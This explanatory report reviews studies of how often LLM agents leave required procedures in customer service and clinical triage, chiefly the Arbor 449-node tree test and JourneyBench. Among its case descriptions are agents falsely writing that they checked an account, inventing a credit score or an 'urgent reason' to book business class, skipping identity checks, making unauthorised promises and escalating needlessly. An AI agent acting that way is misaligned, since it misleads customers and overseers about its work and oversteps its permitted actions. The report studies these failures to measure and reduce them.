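# How Often Language-Model Agents Leave Required Decision Pathways in Customer Service and Healthcare, and Why

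## Required pathways and how language models are asked to follow them

Banks, shops, airlines and health services increasingly use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to talk with customers and patients. They usually give the model a procedure that specifies what to ask next, what to disclose, when to refuse and when to bring in a person. A model that can also operate software, for instance to look up an account or file a form, is called an agent. Agents often depart from the procedure, and this can be hard to notice because the conversation still reads well and the customer seems to get what they wanted.

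For example, a customer calls a bank's agent and says that a cash machine paid out $60 but the account shows a $100 withdrawal. The agent finds the withdrawal, reads back the amount and the reason for the complaint, and asks, "Shall I file this dispute for you?" The customer says yes. The agent files it, and every field in the record is correct.

This bank, however, wants customers to confirm such complaints in writing. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires this must tell customers when they report the error by phone and give them the address for the letter. The agent did neither. If a bank cannot finish its investigation within ten business days, the rule allows it up to 45 days, but it normally has to credit the disputed money in the meantime (*§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator). It does not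 have to do so if it required written confirmation and none arrived within ten business days of the call. A customer who was never told about the letter could therefore be without the $40 for weeks. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of call into a test item.

A required pathway is the sequence of steps and branches that an organisation prescribes for a type of conversation. The document that sets it out is a standard operating procedure, or SOP. The pathway can be drawn as a graph in which each step is a node and each permitted move from one step to the next is an edge, often with a condition attached. Casella and Wang (2025), in *Performant LLM Agentic Framework for Conversational AI*, drew one for a healthcare call centre. At the first node, the agent greets the caller. At the next, it asks whether the caller has insurance through a US public programme (Medicaid,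 Medicare or Tricare) or through an employer. Each public programme leads to a node where the agent apologises and says it cannot help. Employer insurance leads to a node where it transfers the call to a licensed agent. Their graph for an internet provider's fault line is larger, with 27 nodes.

An SOP can also be written as pages of ordinary instructions instead of a graph, as in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents. Its retail agent must establish who the customer is, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID, and must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The required order can also include steps after the action. In the telecom SOP that *PolicyGuide* (2026) analyses, the agent may send a payment request only for a bill it has confirmed as overdue, may take the payment only once the customer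 accepts the request, and must then check that the bill shows as paid.

Escalation means handing the conversation to a person or an emergency service when a rule requires it. *CPGPrompt* (2026) converts clinical guidelines into decision trees, where a "thunderclap headache" (a sudden, very severe one) leads straight to a referral or other action. Under the shop's SOP in *τ-bench*, the agent should transfer the customer "if and only if" the request falls outside what it can do.

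### Phone menus and symptom checkers

Organisations automated such pathways long before language models, and the older software followed the steps in order because it had no other path available. Phone menus, also called interactive voice response (IVR), are a familiar example. In VoiceXML, a language for phone dialogues that the web standards body W3C (2001) published in draft, a call consists of forms, which give and collect information, and menus, which offer a choice of what comes next. If a form names no successor, the call ends. W3C's *Dialogue*, a slide on the language, describes the result as "basically, a finite state automaton", a machine that is always in exactly one state and moves only along the transitions its designer defined. If no transition bypasses the identity check, the caller can't skip it.

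In *What's wrong with IVR self-service*, Dean (2008) surveyed consumers and found that they thought phone menus slower and less customisable than a human operator, and strongly preferred the operator. Speed still mattered most to their satisfaction, so the menus' rigidity may not have been the main problem. *Customer service on hold*, in The Conversation, describes another survey in which half the respondents had begun their latest customer-service contact with a phone menu, and menus were among the least-liked automated formats. A menu offers only the options its author thought of, so a caller with two problems, or with one that isn't listed, has to pick the closest match or wait for a person.

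England's healthcare system uses NHS Pathways, a set of linked algorithms that connect questions to levels of care. Call handlers without clinical training read the questions out. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, questions about life-threatening problems come before less urgent ones. *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, a page from RCGP, the professional body for family doctors, puts the volume at over 15 million calls a year. The public can also answer the questions online without a handler. The NHS tells these users that being asked more questions probably means their problem is less serious, which follows from the fixed order.

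Symptom checkers also removed the handler. In *Sorting out symptoms*, Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016) describe how they built one, Babylon Check, for a London health company. Each answer can lead to another question, a piece of advice, or a "trigger" that fires only when several conditions hold at once, such as chest pain with shortness of breath. These combinations are red flags that point to emergency care. Less alarming answers add to or subtract from a running score. At the end, the program discards any advice that the answers rule out and shows the most urgent outcome left. The designers wanted anyone auditing the system to be able to find out why it gave a piece of advice and on whose authority, and this kind of graph makes that fairly easy.

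A system can follow its rules perfectly and still be of little use. Writing a separate outcome for every possible path is impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially, and twelve yes-or-no questions already make 4,096. Users also get irritated by questions that seem unrelated to their complaint. In an evaluation that Middleton and colleagues cite, earlier symptom checkers gave the right advice in 80% of emergencies, but in only 55% of cases that needed less urgent care and 33% of cases where self-care was enough. One checker sent everybody to emergency care, whatever their symptoms.

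Unlike a phone menu, a language model can usually reply sensibly when customers explain a problem in their own words, raise two matters at once, or change their minds halfway. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells contact-centre software, makes this reasonable case against the phone menu. But the organisation gives up some control over the order of steps, which is built into a phone menu's program. A language model receives that order as text among other text, and can write a fluent reply that ignores it.

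### How an agent works

*PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes the usual setup on a commercial platform. At every turn, the model receives one long input containing, in order, the system prompt, the conversation so far, and a list of the tools the model may use. The customer never sees the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the platform and the business. The model then produces a reply to the customer, a tool call (a request in a fixed format, such as "cancel order 4471"), or a marker that routes the conversation to another agent or a person. If the model makes a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the input, and the model runs again.

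The plain version of this set-up keeps no separate record of the agent's place in the pathway, so the model has to work it out again from the transcript at each turn.

Some tools enforce rules themselves. In *τ-bench*, the shop's exchange tool returns an error if the order has not been delivered. The airline's tools do not check whether a ticket permits changes, and under the SOP the agent must check this before calling them. Which rules an agent can break therefore depends partly on how the tools were built.

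When SOPs and guidelines are long, software can search them during the conversation and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval. In one configuration in *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026), the model GPT-4o writes three search queries for each patient's case, and a search system returns the five best-matching guideline passages for each query. Retrieval gives the model less to read, but the model must still decide which passage applies and what has to come first.

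A single-prompt agent gets the whole procedure in its instructions and keeps track of its own position. Balaji and colleagues build one by writing the entire SOP graph as if-then sentences and listing the tools for every node. They compare it with an agent under an external controller, which is software outside the conversing model that records the position in the pathway and limits or guides the next step. Their controller shows the model one node at a time. When a tool returns a result, such as a risk level, the controller checks it against the conditions on the outgoing edges, picks the next node, and replaces the model's instructions and available tools. During the identity check in a loan application, for example, the model has no tool for approving the loan.

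Controllers differ in how much they control. Casella and Wang's controller works out the current position after the fact, by asking a language model which node the conversation has reached or by measuring how closely the agent's last reply resembles the text of nearby nodes, so its record can be wrong. Yu and colleagues' software holds back only the final step. The agent drafts the dispute, and the software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details, but the model still decides whether to give the notice about the letter. As *PolicyGuide* points out for the overdue bill, a controller that only vets actions before they happen can block a payment but can't make the agent check afterwards that the payment went through.

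### Kinds of deviation

A deviation is any departure from the required pathway. The common kinds are these:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Skipped step | The agent starts on an account request without running the authentication check |
| Wrong branch | A caller with Tricare, whom the pathway turns away, gets a transfer to the licensed agent |
| Acting without required information | The agent requests a credit evaluation although the applicant has not given an ID number |
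| Forbidden action | The agent changes a flight's destination from LaGuardia to JFK, although the airline does not permit new destinations |
| Unauthorised promise | The agent offers a $100 certificate to a customer who does not qualify for one |
| Missed escalation | A patient reports a thunderclap headache and the agent goes on to its next routine question |
| Needless escalation | The agent transfers a customer to a person over a request it could have handled itself |

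The destination change, the certificate and the needless transfer all come from test conversations that Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed by hand in *Beyond Task Completion*. These kinds of departure overlap. For example, Chaitanya and Gundakaram describe agents that hand customers to a human without trying the self-service steps, which is both a skipped step and a needless escalation. They also treat steps in the wrong order as a separate class, such as asking why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether the customer can.

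Drift is narrower than deviation. It means deviation that becomes more likely as a conversation goes on, or that accumulates because one departure leads to the next. The agent in the bank call made a one-off error, and nothing about that call suggests drift. Long conversations are not enough to show it either. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of deviating at each step. The chance of at least one deviation in n steps is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five steps and 45% for thirty, with no drift at all. To show drift, a test has to find that the risk per step rises, or that early departures cause later ones. (Chaitanya and Gundakaram use the word for something else, a deployed agent whose behaviour changes over days or weeks while its instructions stay the same.)

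Factual errors are mostly a separate matter from skipped steps. One agent in Cao and colleagues' transcripts rebooked a customer on the correct flight but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. when its own tool had returned 11 p.m. When an agent skips a step, it may often have every fact it needs and still not do what the procedure requires. But if an SOP forbids the agent to make things up, as the ones in *τ-bench* do, an invented departure time also breaks a rule.

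An agent can also do harm by following the pathway exactly. Suppose the bank's SOP told the agent not to open an investigation until the customer's letter arrived. Regulation E requires the bank to begin promptly after the phone call. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve's publication for banks, Consumer Compliance Outlook, lists failure to do so among common violations. An agent that waited for the letter would not be deviating from its pathway. The fault would lie with whoever wrote the SOP, and an agent that followed the SOP more reliably would delay investigations more often.

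### How tests score a conversation

Tests of agents usually replace the customer with a second language model, the simulated customer, which gets a short brief that the agent cannot see. In one *τ-bench* brief, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one is possible, she would choose whichever saves more money. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Its wording varies between runs, so researchers can repeat a task to see whether the agent copes with the variation. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Balaji and colleagues found that theirs invented details missing from the brief and ended conversations too early, and careless scoring would count both as the agent's errors.

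An outcome check tests whether the final result is right. In *τ-bench*, the software compares the final database with the one correct version and checks whether the agent told the customer any figures they needed. This is quick and leaves little to opinion. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm.

A process check examines how the agent reached the outcome, using the transcript and the log of tool calls. Ordinary code can check some requirements, such as whether the customer's confirmation came before the submission. Other requirements depend on the meaning of what was said, such as whether an agent promised a refund it had no authority to promise. For those, most of these tests use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the conversation against a checklist and gives its reasons. The bank call passes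 the outcome check but fails the process check, which Yu and colleagues call a false-pass.

LLM judges need strict instructions. An agent can write that it has checked an account when it hasn't, so Chaitanya and Gundakaram's judge may count a tool call only if it appears in the log. Even then, a judge can misread the evidence. Cao and colleagues found one that mistook an agent's explicit refusal for an approval.

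## A 449-node clinical triage tree in a single prompt

A test doesn't need an LLM judge if people have already marked the correct next node for every turn of a conversation. In *Arbor*, Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) built such a test at Sword Health, a digital health company that runs pain-management programmes. They gave a single-prompt agent the whole decision tree from a triage service already in use and measured how often the agent reached the right node. They then ran the same models under Arbor, the company's external controller, which shows the model one node at a time.

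The tree has 449 nodes and 980 edges, with a maximum depth of 19 levels and an average of about two outgoing edges per node. Its full text is about 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), roughly the length of a novel. A single-prompt agent must reread all of it at every turn. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, could not be tested because the tree did not fit into their input.

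The test conversations were 20 written exchanges between patients and human clinicians that had all reached an end point of the tree. For each of the 174 turns, annotators recorded the node before the patient's message and the node that should follow it. The model received the conversation up to that message, and its answer counted as correct only if it finished on the node that annotators had recorded as next. Silva and colleagues call the share of correct answers turn accuracy.

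The researchers tested ten configurations of eight models. Three of the configurations were GPT-5 at minimal, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. Each configuration attempted each turn five times with each method, so each produced 870 answers per method.

That number is weaker evidence than it appears because the answers cover only 174 turns from 20 conversations. Silva and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where a model allowed it. The variation between the five runs (a standard deviation of 0.4 to 3.8 points) therefore shows how consistent a model is on these patients, but is little guide to how it would do with others. If the 174 turns were a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin would be about 7 points either way for an accuracy near 59% and about 5 points for one near 88%. Turns from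 the same conversation probably resemble each other, so the true margins are wider.

### How Arbor moves through the tree

Before a conversation starts, software converts the tree into an edge list. Each entry describes one permitted move by its starting node, its destination node, the question, the answer that triggers the move, and any extra context. The software also checks that every node is reachable, every edge leads to an existing node, and every loop has an exit. Clinicians can reword a question or add a branch in the source document without changing the agent's code.

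During the conversation, a database stores the current node. Each message from the patient sets off the same sequence:

1. The software retrieves the edges that leave the current node, and no other part of the tree.
2. The model receives those edges, the recent conversation, and facts such as which programmes the patient is eligible for. It writes out its reasoning, then picks one edge or answers "stay", which means that it needs more information.
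3. If the model picked an edge, the software moves to the new node and repeats the first two steps there. The loop ends when the model answers "stay" or reaches a node with no outgoing edges.
4. A separate call to the model writes the message. It receives the current node's question, the conversation, and the reasoning from the previous call, so it knows what is still missing.

Suppose a tree has questions about where the pain is, how long it has lasted and whether there is any numbness, in that order. The patient answers the first question with "my lower back, for about three weeks". The first call picks the edge for back pain. The second moves on again because the patient has already given the duration. The third stays at the numbness question because the patient hasn't mentioned numbness, and the last call writes a message asking about it.

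The model can't jump to an unrelated part of the tree, because it never receives the edges that lead there. It can still pick the wrong edge from the few it receives, leave a node too early, or stay there too long.

The single-prompt agent receives the same tree as one structured document, and it navigates and writes in one call. The two methods therefore differ in input length, whether software stores the position in the tree, how they divide the work between calls, and how the instructions are worded. Silva and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so their results can show that the combination works but not which part of it is responsible.

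The stored position may have helped Arbor a good deal in this test. Arbor starts each turn at a known node, presumably the one the annotators marked, whereas the single-prompt agent is instructed to infer its node from the chat.

### Accuracy by model

Turn accuracy averaged 58.8% with the single prompt and 88.2% with Arbor across the ten configurations. The table shows Silva and colleagues' results for each configuration, with the mean time and cost per turn.

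| Model | Accuracy, single prompt | Accuracy, Arbor | Seconds, single prompt | Seconds, Arbor | US cents, single prompt | US cents, Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 90.9% | 20.9 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 82.8% | 90.8% | 35.4 | 29.7 | 17.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 80.6% | 90.8% | 24.1 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 90.8% | 29.7 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 1.0 |
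| GPT-5, minimal effort | 62.8% | 92.1% | 10.7 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.2% | 90.7% | 84.4 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 90.7% | 14.1 | 5.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 91.1% | 9.1 | 17.6 | 43.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.3% | 87.7% | 81.5 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.9% | 66.7% | 28.4 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 0.06 |

Few of these models gained close to the average of 29 points. Gemini 3 Flash gained 7 points and Qwen3 30B gained 52. A company already using one of the best single-prompt configurations would gain much less than the average from Arbor. Still, Arbor cut Gemini 3 Flash's error rate from 16% to 9%, which is a worthwhile improvement in triage.

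Reasoning effort made a large difference to the single-prompt agent. GPT-5 reached 62.8% at minimal effort, 80.6% at medium and 82.8% at high. The gain from medium to high is too small to mean much in a sample of this size, but the gain from minimal to medium more than justifies the extra cent or so per turn and 13 extra seconds. Under Arbor, reasoning effort made no visible difference, with 92.1% at minimal and 90.8% at both medium and high. Extra effort may add little there because each choice is small and Arbor's instructions already make every model write out its reasoning before choosing.

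Silva and colleagues conclude that accuracy with a single prompt depends on how capable the model is, but their results fit this only loosely. Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro by 9 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Qwen3 235B, a model that anyone can download. Response time may be a better guide to accuracy. Among the proprietary models, the three configurations that answered within 15 seconds all scored below 63%, and the four that took more than 20 seconds all scored above 74%. Response time is a crude measure of how much a model reasons, since it also depends on the provider's hardware, but the pattern agrees with the GPT-5 comparison, in which only the reasoning effort changed.

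Under Arbor, nine of the ten configurations scored between 87.7% and 92.1%, and the tenth, Qwen3 30B, scored 66.7%. Even with so few choices at each node, this small model took the wrong one or stopped in the wrong place on a third of turns. *Arbor* (2026), Sword Health's announcement of the study, describes all evaluated models as converging near 90%, which is not true of Qwen3 30B.

The scoring may explain why such different models stopped at nearly the same level. The annotators accepted one path per turn. If that path moved to another node and the model asked a clarifying question instead, the answer counted as an error, even though the instructions for both methods told the model to stay and ask when it was unsure. In a post on the company's website, also titled *Arbor*, Silva calls this "a deliberately strict bar" and accepts that a clarifying question could sometimes be defensible.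 Silva and colleagues don't report how often two annotators would have chosen the same node. If all the models failed on the same few ambiguous turns, Arbor's real error rate is lower than the table implies. The rule may also have lowered the single-prompt agent's score, perhaps by more, because a model unsure of its place in the tree has more reason to ask.

Turn accuracy also gives all errors the same weight, so asking two harmless questions in the wrong order lowers the score as much as missing a sign that the patient needs urgent care. Silva and colleagues did not measure safety separately, so these figures don't show how many of the wrong turns would have put a patient at risk.

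### Time, cost and the quality of the messages

Arbor cut the average time per turn from 33.8 to 14.5 seconds. Two models account for most of that drop. On the servers used for the test, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B each took over 80 seconds per turn with the full tree in the prompt, and less than 10 seconds with Arbor. Without them, the average falls by about a quarter, from 21.6 to 16.3 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 slowed from 9.1 to 17.6 seconds. An ordinary turn in Arbor takes at least three calls: one to move to the next node, one to decide to stay there, and one to write the message. A model that is already fast at reading long inputs loses more time on the extra calls than it saves by reading less. Even 9.1 seconds would be a long silence in a phone conversation, and Silva and colleagues say the delay could be a problem for voice.

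The saving in cost is more consistent. Silva and colleagues put it at 14.4 times on average, from about 17 cents a turn to about one. Nearly all of the single prompt's cost comes from reading the tree again. At $3 per million input tokens, a list price for Claude Sonnet, 120,000 tokens cost 36 cents, out of a total of 43 cents per turn. Over a conversation of average length, that model would cost about $3.74 with the single prompt and 23 cents with Arbor. (For the models that anyone can download, the costs are estimates of computing time on one particular setup, so the ratios for those are less reliable.)

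Splitting the work could have made the messages stilted, since the model that writes them is given only one node. To check, Silva and colleagues took 50 cases in which both methods had chosen the correct node. GPT-5 at minimal effort wrote the messages for both methods, and three licensed physical therapists judged all 100. They accepted or rejected each message on clinical and conversational grounds, then rated the accepted ones from 1 (correct but robotic) to 4 (indistinguishable from a person's writing). They accepted 97.3% of Arbor's messages and all of those from the single prompt. The mean ratings were 3.67 for Arbor and 3.62 for the single prompt, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.455).

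A sample of 50 cases could not have revealed a small loss of quality, but the result makes a large one unlikely. The therapists' approval is also weak evidence that an agent follows the pathway. They accepted every message they reviewed from the single-prompt agent, but it was at the wrong node on 37% of turns in the main test, and the therapists never saw those turns.

### From single turns to whole conversations

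If errors are independent, a model that is right on 88% of turns would still make at least one error in most conversations. The 20 conversations averaged 8.7 turns, so a model with turn accuracy p would have a p^8.7 chance of making no errors in a conversation of that length. At 58.8% accuracy per turn, about 1% of conversations would be free of error. At 88.2%, about a third would be, and at 92.1%, the best result in the table, just under half. For 90% of conversations to be free of error, the model would need to be right on 98.8% of turns.

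*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to give the number of turns after which the chance of a faultless run falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance falls to 50% after 1.3 turns at 58.8% accuracy and after 5.5 turns at 88.2%. The number of turns rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, doubling from 34 at 98% to 69 at 99%.

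These calculations rest on assumptions that probably do not hold, including that every conversation has the average length. If half the conversations had four turns and half had thirteen, the overall error-free shares would rise from 1% to about 6% and from a third to about 40%, because short conversations are far more likely to be error-free.

Whether errors are independent from turn to turn matters more. At 88.2%, a model gets about 20 of the 174 turns wrong. Those errors could be spread one per conversation, leaving none of the 20 conversations error-free, or they could all fall in three difficult conversations, leaving the other 17 without errors. Silva and colleagues report accuracy only by turn, so their figures fit either case.

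Evidence from another kind of task suggests that errors do cluster. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of up to 20 linked software tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them individually. If its errors were independent, it would have passed 35% of the 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step of a chain. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that does well on the early tasks in a given setting tends to do well on the later ones too. Triage errors might cluster in a similar way, since a clear and cooperative patient could make every step easier.

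Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them add one word's number to a running total at every turn. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of very large models, but not of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

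Sword's test could not have detected drift, because the model's own earlier mistakes never entered the conversation history. At every turn, the model received the clinician's actual conversation up to that point. The figures therefore measure only the risk of leaving the pathway from a correct starting point.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake matters at least as much as how often it makes one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the simple power formula "only a baseline" and adds recovery to it. In its example, which uses illustrative rather than measured numbers, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step. A run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently and some chance of correcting itself. With these same rates, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never corrected, and about 60% survive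 if the chance of correction is 25% per step.

In live use, Arbor might recover poorly from mistakes. Once it has stored the wrong node, the model can choose only from the edges that leave that node on the next turn. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that Arbor moves only forwards unless the tree's designers add edges that lead back, and that it cannot detect when its stored position no longer matches the conversation. A patient who says "sorry, I meant the other knee" could be stuck on the wrong branch. The single-prompt agent works out its position afresh each turn with the whole tree in its prompt, so it could in principle return to the right branch, although its own misplaced questions would still be in the transcript. Silva and colleagues report no results for complete conversations conducted by either agent, which would be needed to determine which recovers better.

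### Smaller procedures and newer models

A single prompt can work well when the procedure is short. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared a single prompt with a controller on travel booking and Zoom support (14 nodes each) and insurance claims (55 nodes). They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored only 43.3% on Sword's tree, and built their controller with LangGraph, the toolkit Arbor also uses. They ran 200 conversations with a simulated customer for each method on each procedure, and an LLM judge scored how well the agent followed the procedure to its end.

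The single prompt failed in 11.5% of the travel conversations, 0.5% of the Zoom ones and 5% of the insurance ones, compared with 24%, 9% and 17% for the controller. The controller needed an extra call at each branch to choose the next node, and a wrong choice could make it skip a phase or loop. A different model, acting as a second judge, also scored the single prompt higher on following the procedure.

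The most obvious difference between the studies is size. The insurance procedure is about 4,000 tokens long, a thirtieth of Sword's tree. Silva and colleagues attribute part of the single prompt's trouble to models overlooking material in the middle of a long input, which should matter less in a procedure this short. But neither study varied size while keeping everything else the same, and their scoring also differed. The judge gave one score for following the procedure over a whole conversation, so it could easily have missed a skipped question that Sword's annotators would have caught. The results are compatible if a single prompt is good enough for a few dozen nodes and fails somewhere before several hundred. It is still unknown where that happens for a given model.

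Sword's test used replies from real patients, who may be harder to follow than invented ones. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), which covers many flowcharts instead of one tree, reports 99.1% accuracy in moving between nodes on replies that language models had written. Sword's sample was still favourable in one respect, since it included only conversations that had reached an end point. The patients were also all seeking physical therapy from the same company and answering a human clinician's questions.

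Arbor's developers ran the test themselves, and Sword sells AI triage that follows its clients' clinical protocols. They published excerpts of the instructions for both methods, and the single-prompt version looks like a reasonable attempt. However, they had less reason to refine it than their own product, and better instructions might have closed some of the gap. Better instructions are very unlikely to have closed all of it for a model at 43%, but for one at 84%, modest changes to the prompt or the scoring could close the remaining 7 points.

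The models tested are also no longer the newest. According to Anthropic's developer notice *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire on 30 November 2026. By then, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) were comparing GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Since the configurations that reasoned most did best with the single prompt, these newer models would probably score well above the 58.8% average, and Arbor's advantage in accuracy would shrink. Its advantage in cost would shrink less, because a single-prompt agent still has to process the whole tree at every turn.

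## Customer-service workflows when information is missing or a tool fails

Sword Health's test left out conversations that ended partway through. In customer service, a caller may not have the account number, or the identity check may return an error. The agent then has to stop, even if the caller wants to continue. JourneyBench, which Balaji and colleagues built to compare their two kinds of agent, includes both situations.

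### How JourneyBench builds its conversations

A language model drafted standard operating procedure (SOP) graphs for ten lines of business in under an hour. Software checked that every node was reachable and that no path looped back on itself. Five contact-centre workers then reviewed each graph for sound logic, coherent descriptions and suitable difficulty. All five reviewers approved only four graphs on all three criteria. Balaji and colleagues used three of them, which cover loan applications, telecoms and e-commerce.

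The software lists every path through a graph and turns each one into a test conversation, with GPT-4o as the simulated customer. It sets the tools' outputs in advance to keep each conversation on its path. For example, if a branch requires a credit score of at least 720, the tool returns 721. The software then makes variants in which either the customer lacks a required detail, such as a customer ID, or a tool returns an error. In both cases, the agent should make only the tool calls that are still possible. This produced 703 conversations, which average 11 turns and 3.3 tool calls.

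Balaji and colleagues tested four models both with a single prompt ("static-prompt agents") and under the controller ("dynamic-prompt agents"). The single prompt instructs the agent to use only the tools of its current section and to satisfy each section's conditions before moving on. The controller enforces both rules in software.

### The User Journey Coverage Score

Balaji and colleagues compare the agent's tool calls with the expected sequence. Suppose that the sequence has L calls, that call i needs Eᵢ values (such as an applicant ID), and that the agent gets Cᵢ of them right. The score for the conversation is then

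s = (C₁ + … + C_L) / (E₁ + … + E_L) if the agent made exactly the expected calls in the expected order, and s = 0 otherwise.

The User Journey Coverage Score, or UJCS, is the mean of s over all conversations.

A loan application, for example, has four expected calls, each needing one value: verify the applicant's identity, fetch the credit report, analyse the credit score, and evaluate the risk.

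| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Makes all four calls in order with the right values | 4/4 = 1 |
| Makes all four calls in order, but enters a credit score of 700 instead of 720 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Leaves out the risk evaluation | 0 |
| Verifies the identity twice | 0 |
| Analyses the credit score before fetching the report | 0 |

The UJCS for these five conversations is 1.75/5, or 0.35. Since no conversation can score above 1, the share of conversations with the right sequence of calls is at least as high as the UJCS. A score of 0.87 therefore means the agent left the expected sequence in at most 13% of conversations.

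The scoring penalizes harmless repeats more than wrong values. In an example from Balaji and colleagues, their own controlled agent sensibly records a customer's income details a second time after the customer changes "salaried" to "self-employed". That would score zero against a sequence that expected one call. A wrong credit score loses only a quarter of the marks here, even though it could change a loan decision. The score also doesn't measure what the agent says or fails to say, so it would not reflect the missing notice in the bank call.

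### Results with and without a controller

| Model | All in order, single prompt | All in order, controller | Tool fails, single prompt | Tool fails, controller | Detail missing, single prompt | Detail missing, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.326 | 0.816 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 | 0.504 | 0.285 | 0.776 | 0.240 | 0.453 |
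| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.345 | 0.256 | 0.332 |

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the controller made no difference when no information was missing and the tools worked. It made a large difference when a tool failed and a smaller one when a detail was missing. A company that tested a single-prompt agent only on conversations without these problems would have missed most of its deviations.

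The scores can be compared between the two designs but not between conditions, because when a tool fails, the expected sequence ends early and the agent has fewer calls to get right. That is probably why GPT-4o-mini under the controller did better with a failed tool (0.816) than when nothing went wrong (0.718). The single-prompt GPT-4o agent fell from 0.871 to 0.511 despite this advantage.

Averaged over the three lines of business, GPT-4o-mini under the controller scored 0.649 and GPT-4o with a single prompt scored 0.564. Balaji and colleagues take this as a sign that structure lets a small model beat a larger one, although the smaller model's lead comes entirely from the disturbed conversations and it trailed by 0.15 in the undisturbed ones.

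One of the published figures for GPT-4o is probably a misprint. For the other seven combinations of model and design, the average over the three conditions matches the average over the three lines of business almost exactly. GPT-4o under the controller averages 0.753 over the conditions but 0.717 over the lines of business. If the error is in one of the condition scores, that score should be about 0.11 lower. The controller would still be ahead when a tool fails or a detail is missing, but its tie in the undisturbed condition could become a loss.

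### Going ahead without required information

Balaji and colleagues read low-scoring conversations by hand. The most telling error they describe is the dependency violation, in which an agent proceeds without information or an earlier result that the next step requires. In one telecoms conversation, the customer has no customer ID and asks whether they can move on. The single-prompt GPT-4o agent answers "No problem at all!" and offers to check for an outage or discuss upgrades. In another, the verification tool fails and the customer asks about an outage downtown. The agent checks and reports an outage, although the SOP requires verification first.

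In both conversations, the customer suggested the deviation. GPT-4o played the customer, and its instructions allow it to move on to the next task when an error stops the agent from finishing the current one. The single prompt may have made the agent more likely to agree, since it repeatedly tells the agent to proceed when the user asks. Telling an unverified caller about a local outage does little harm, but an agent that agreed as readily during a loan application could assess someone's credit without knowing who they are.

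The controller prevents this by withholding the next node's tools when the identity check returns an error, because none of the conditions for moving on is met. In the outage conversation, GPT-4o-mini under the controller replied that it had no tool for that check. This reply kept to the pathway but was not very helpful, because it didn't tell the customer that verification had to come first.

A missing detail is harder for the controller to catch, because a model at the right node with the right tool can still call that tool with a made-up value. Balaji and colleagues found invented values with both designs, though less often under the controller. In their example, the customer gives a credit score of 720, but the agent uses 700, a sample value from the tool's description. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, report a case from travel booking that looks more deliberate, in which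 agents often tried to book business class after making up the "urgent reason" that the rules require.

Some of the low scores for missing details may be due to flaws in the test. In one conversation, the simulated customer hadn't been given a payment method but answered "credit card" when asked. The agent then validated the order, as it would for a real customer. Balaji and colleagues don't say how common such cases were or whether they removed them from the scores. They also don't explain how they handled cases where the missing detail is needed for the first call, which leaves the expected sequence empty and makes the score 0/0.

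All four models date from 2024, so these levels are out of date, and there appear to be no published JourneyBench scores for newer models. Balaji and colleagues spent $389 on the test and say the cost limited how many models they could include. Their employer, Observe.AI, runs agents with this kind of controller in its clients' contact centres. Balaji and colleagues write that these agents reliably handle over 6,000 calls a day, but they give no adherence rate for those calls. The paper compares the simulated conversations with live calls, using an LLM judge and the company's quality checklist, but the checklist covers things like tone and whether the agent understood the request.

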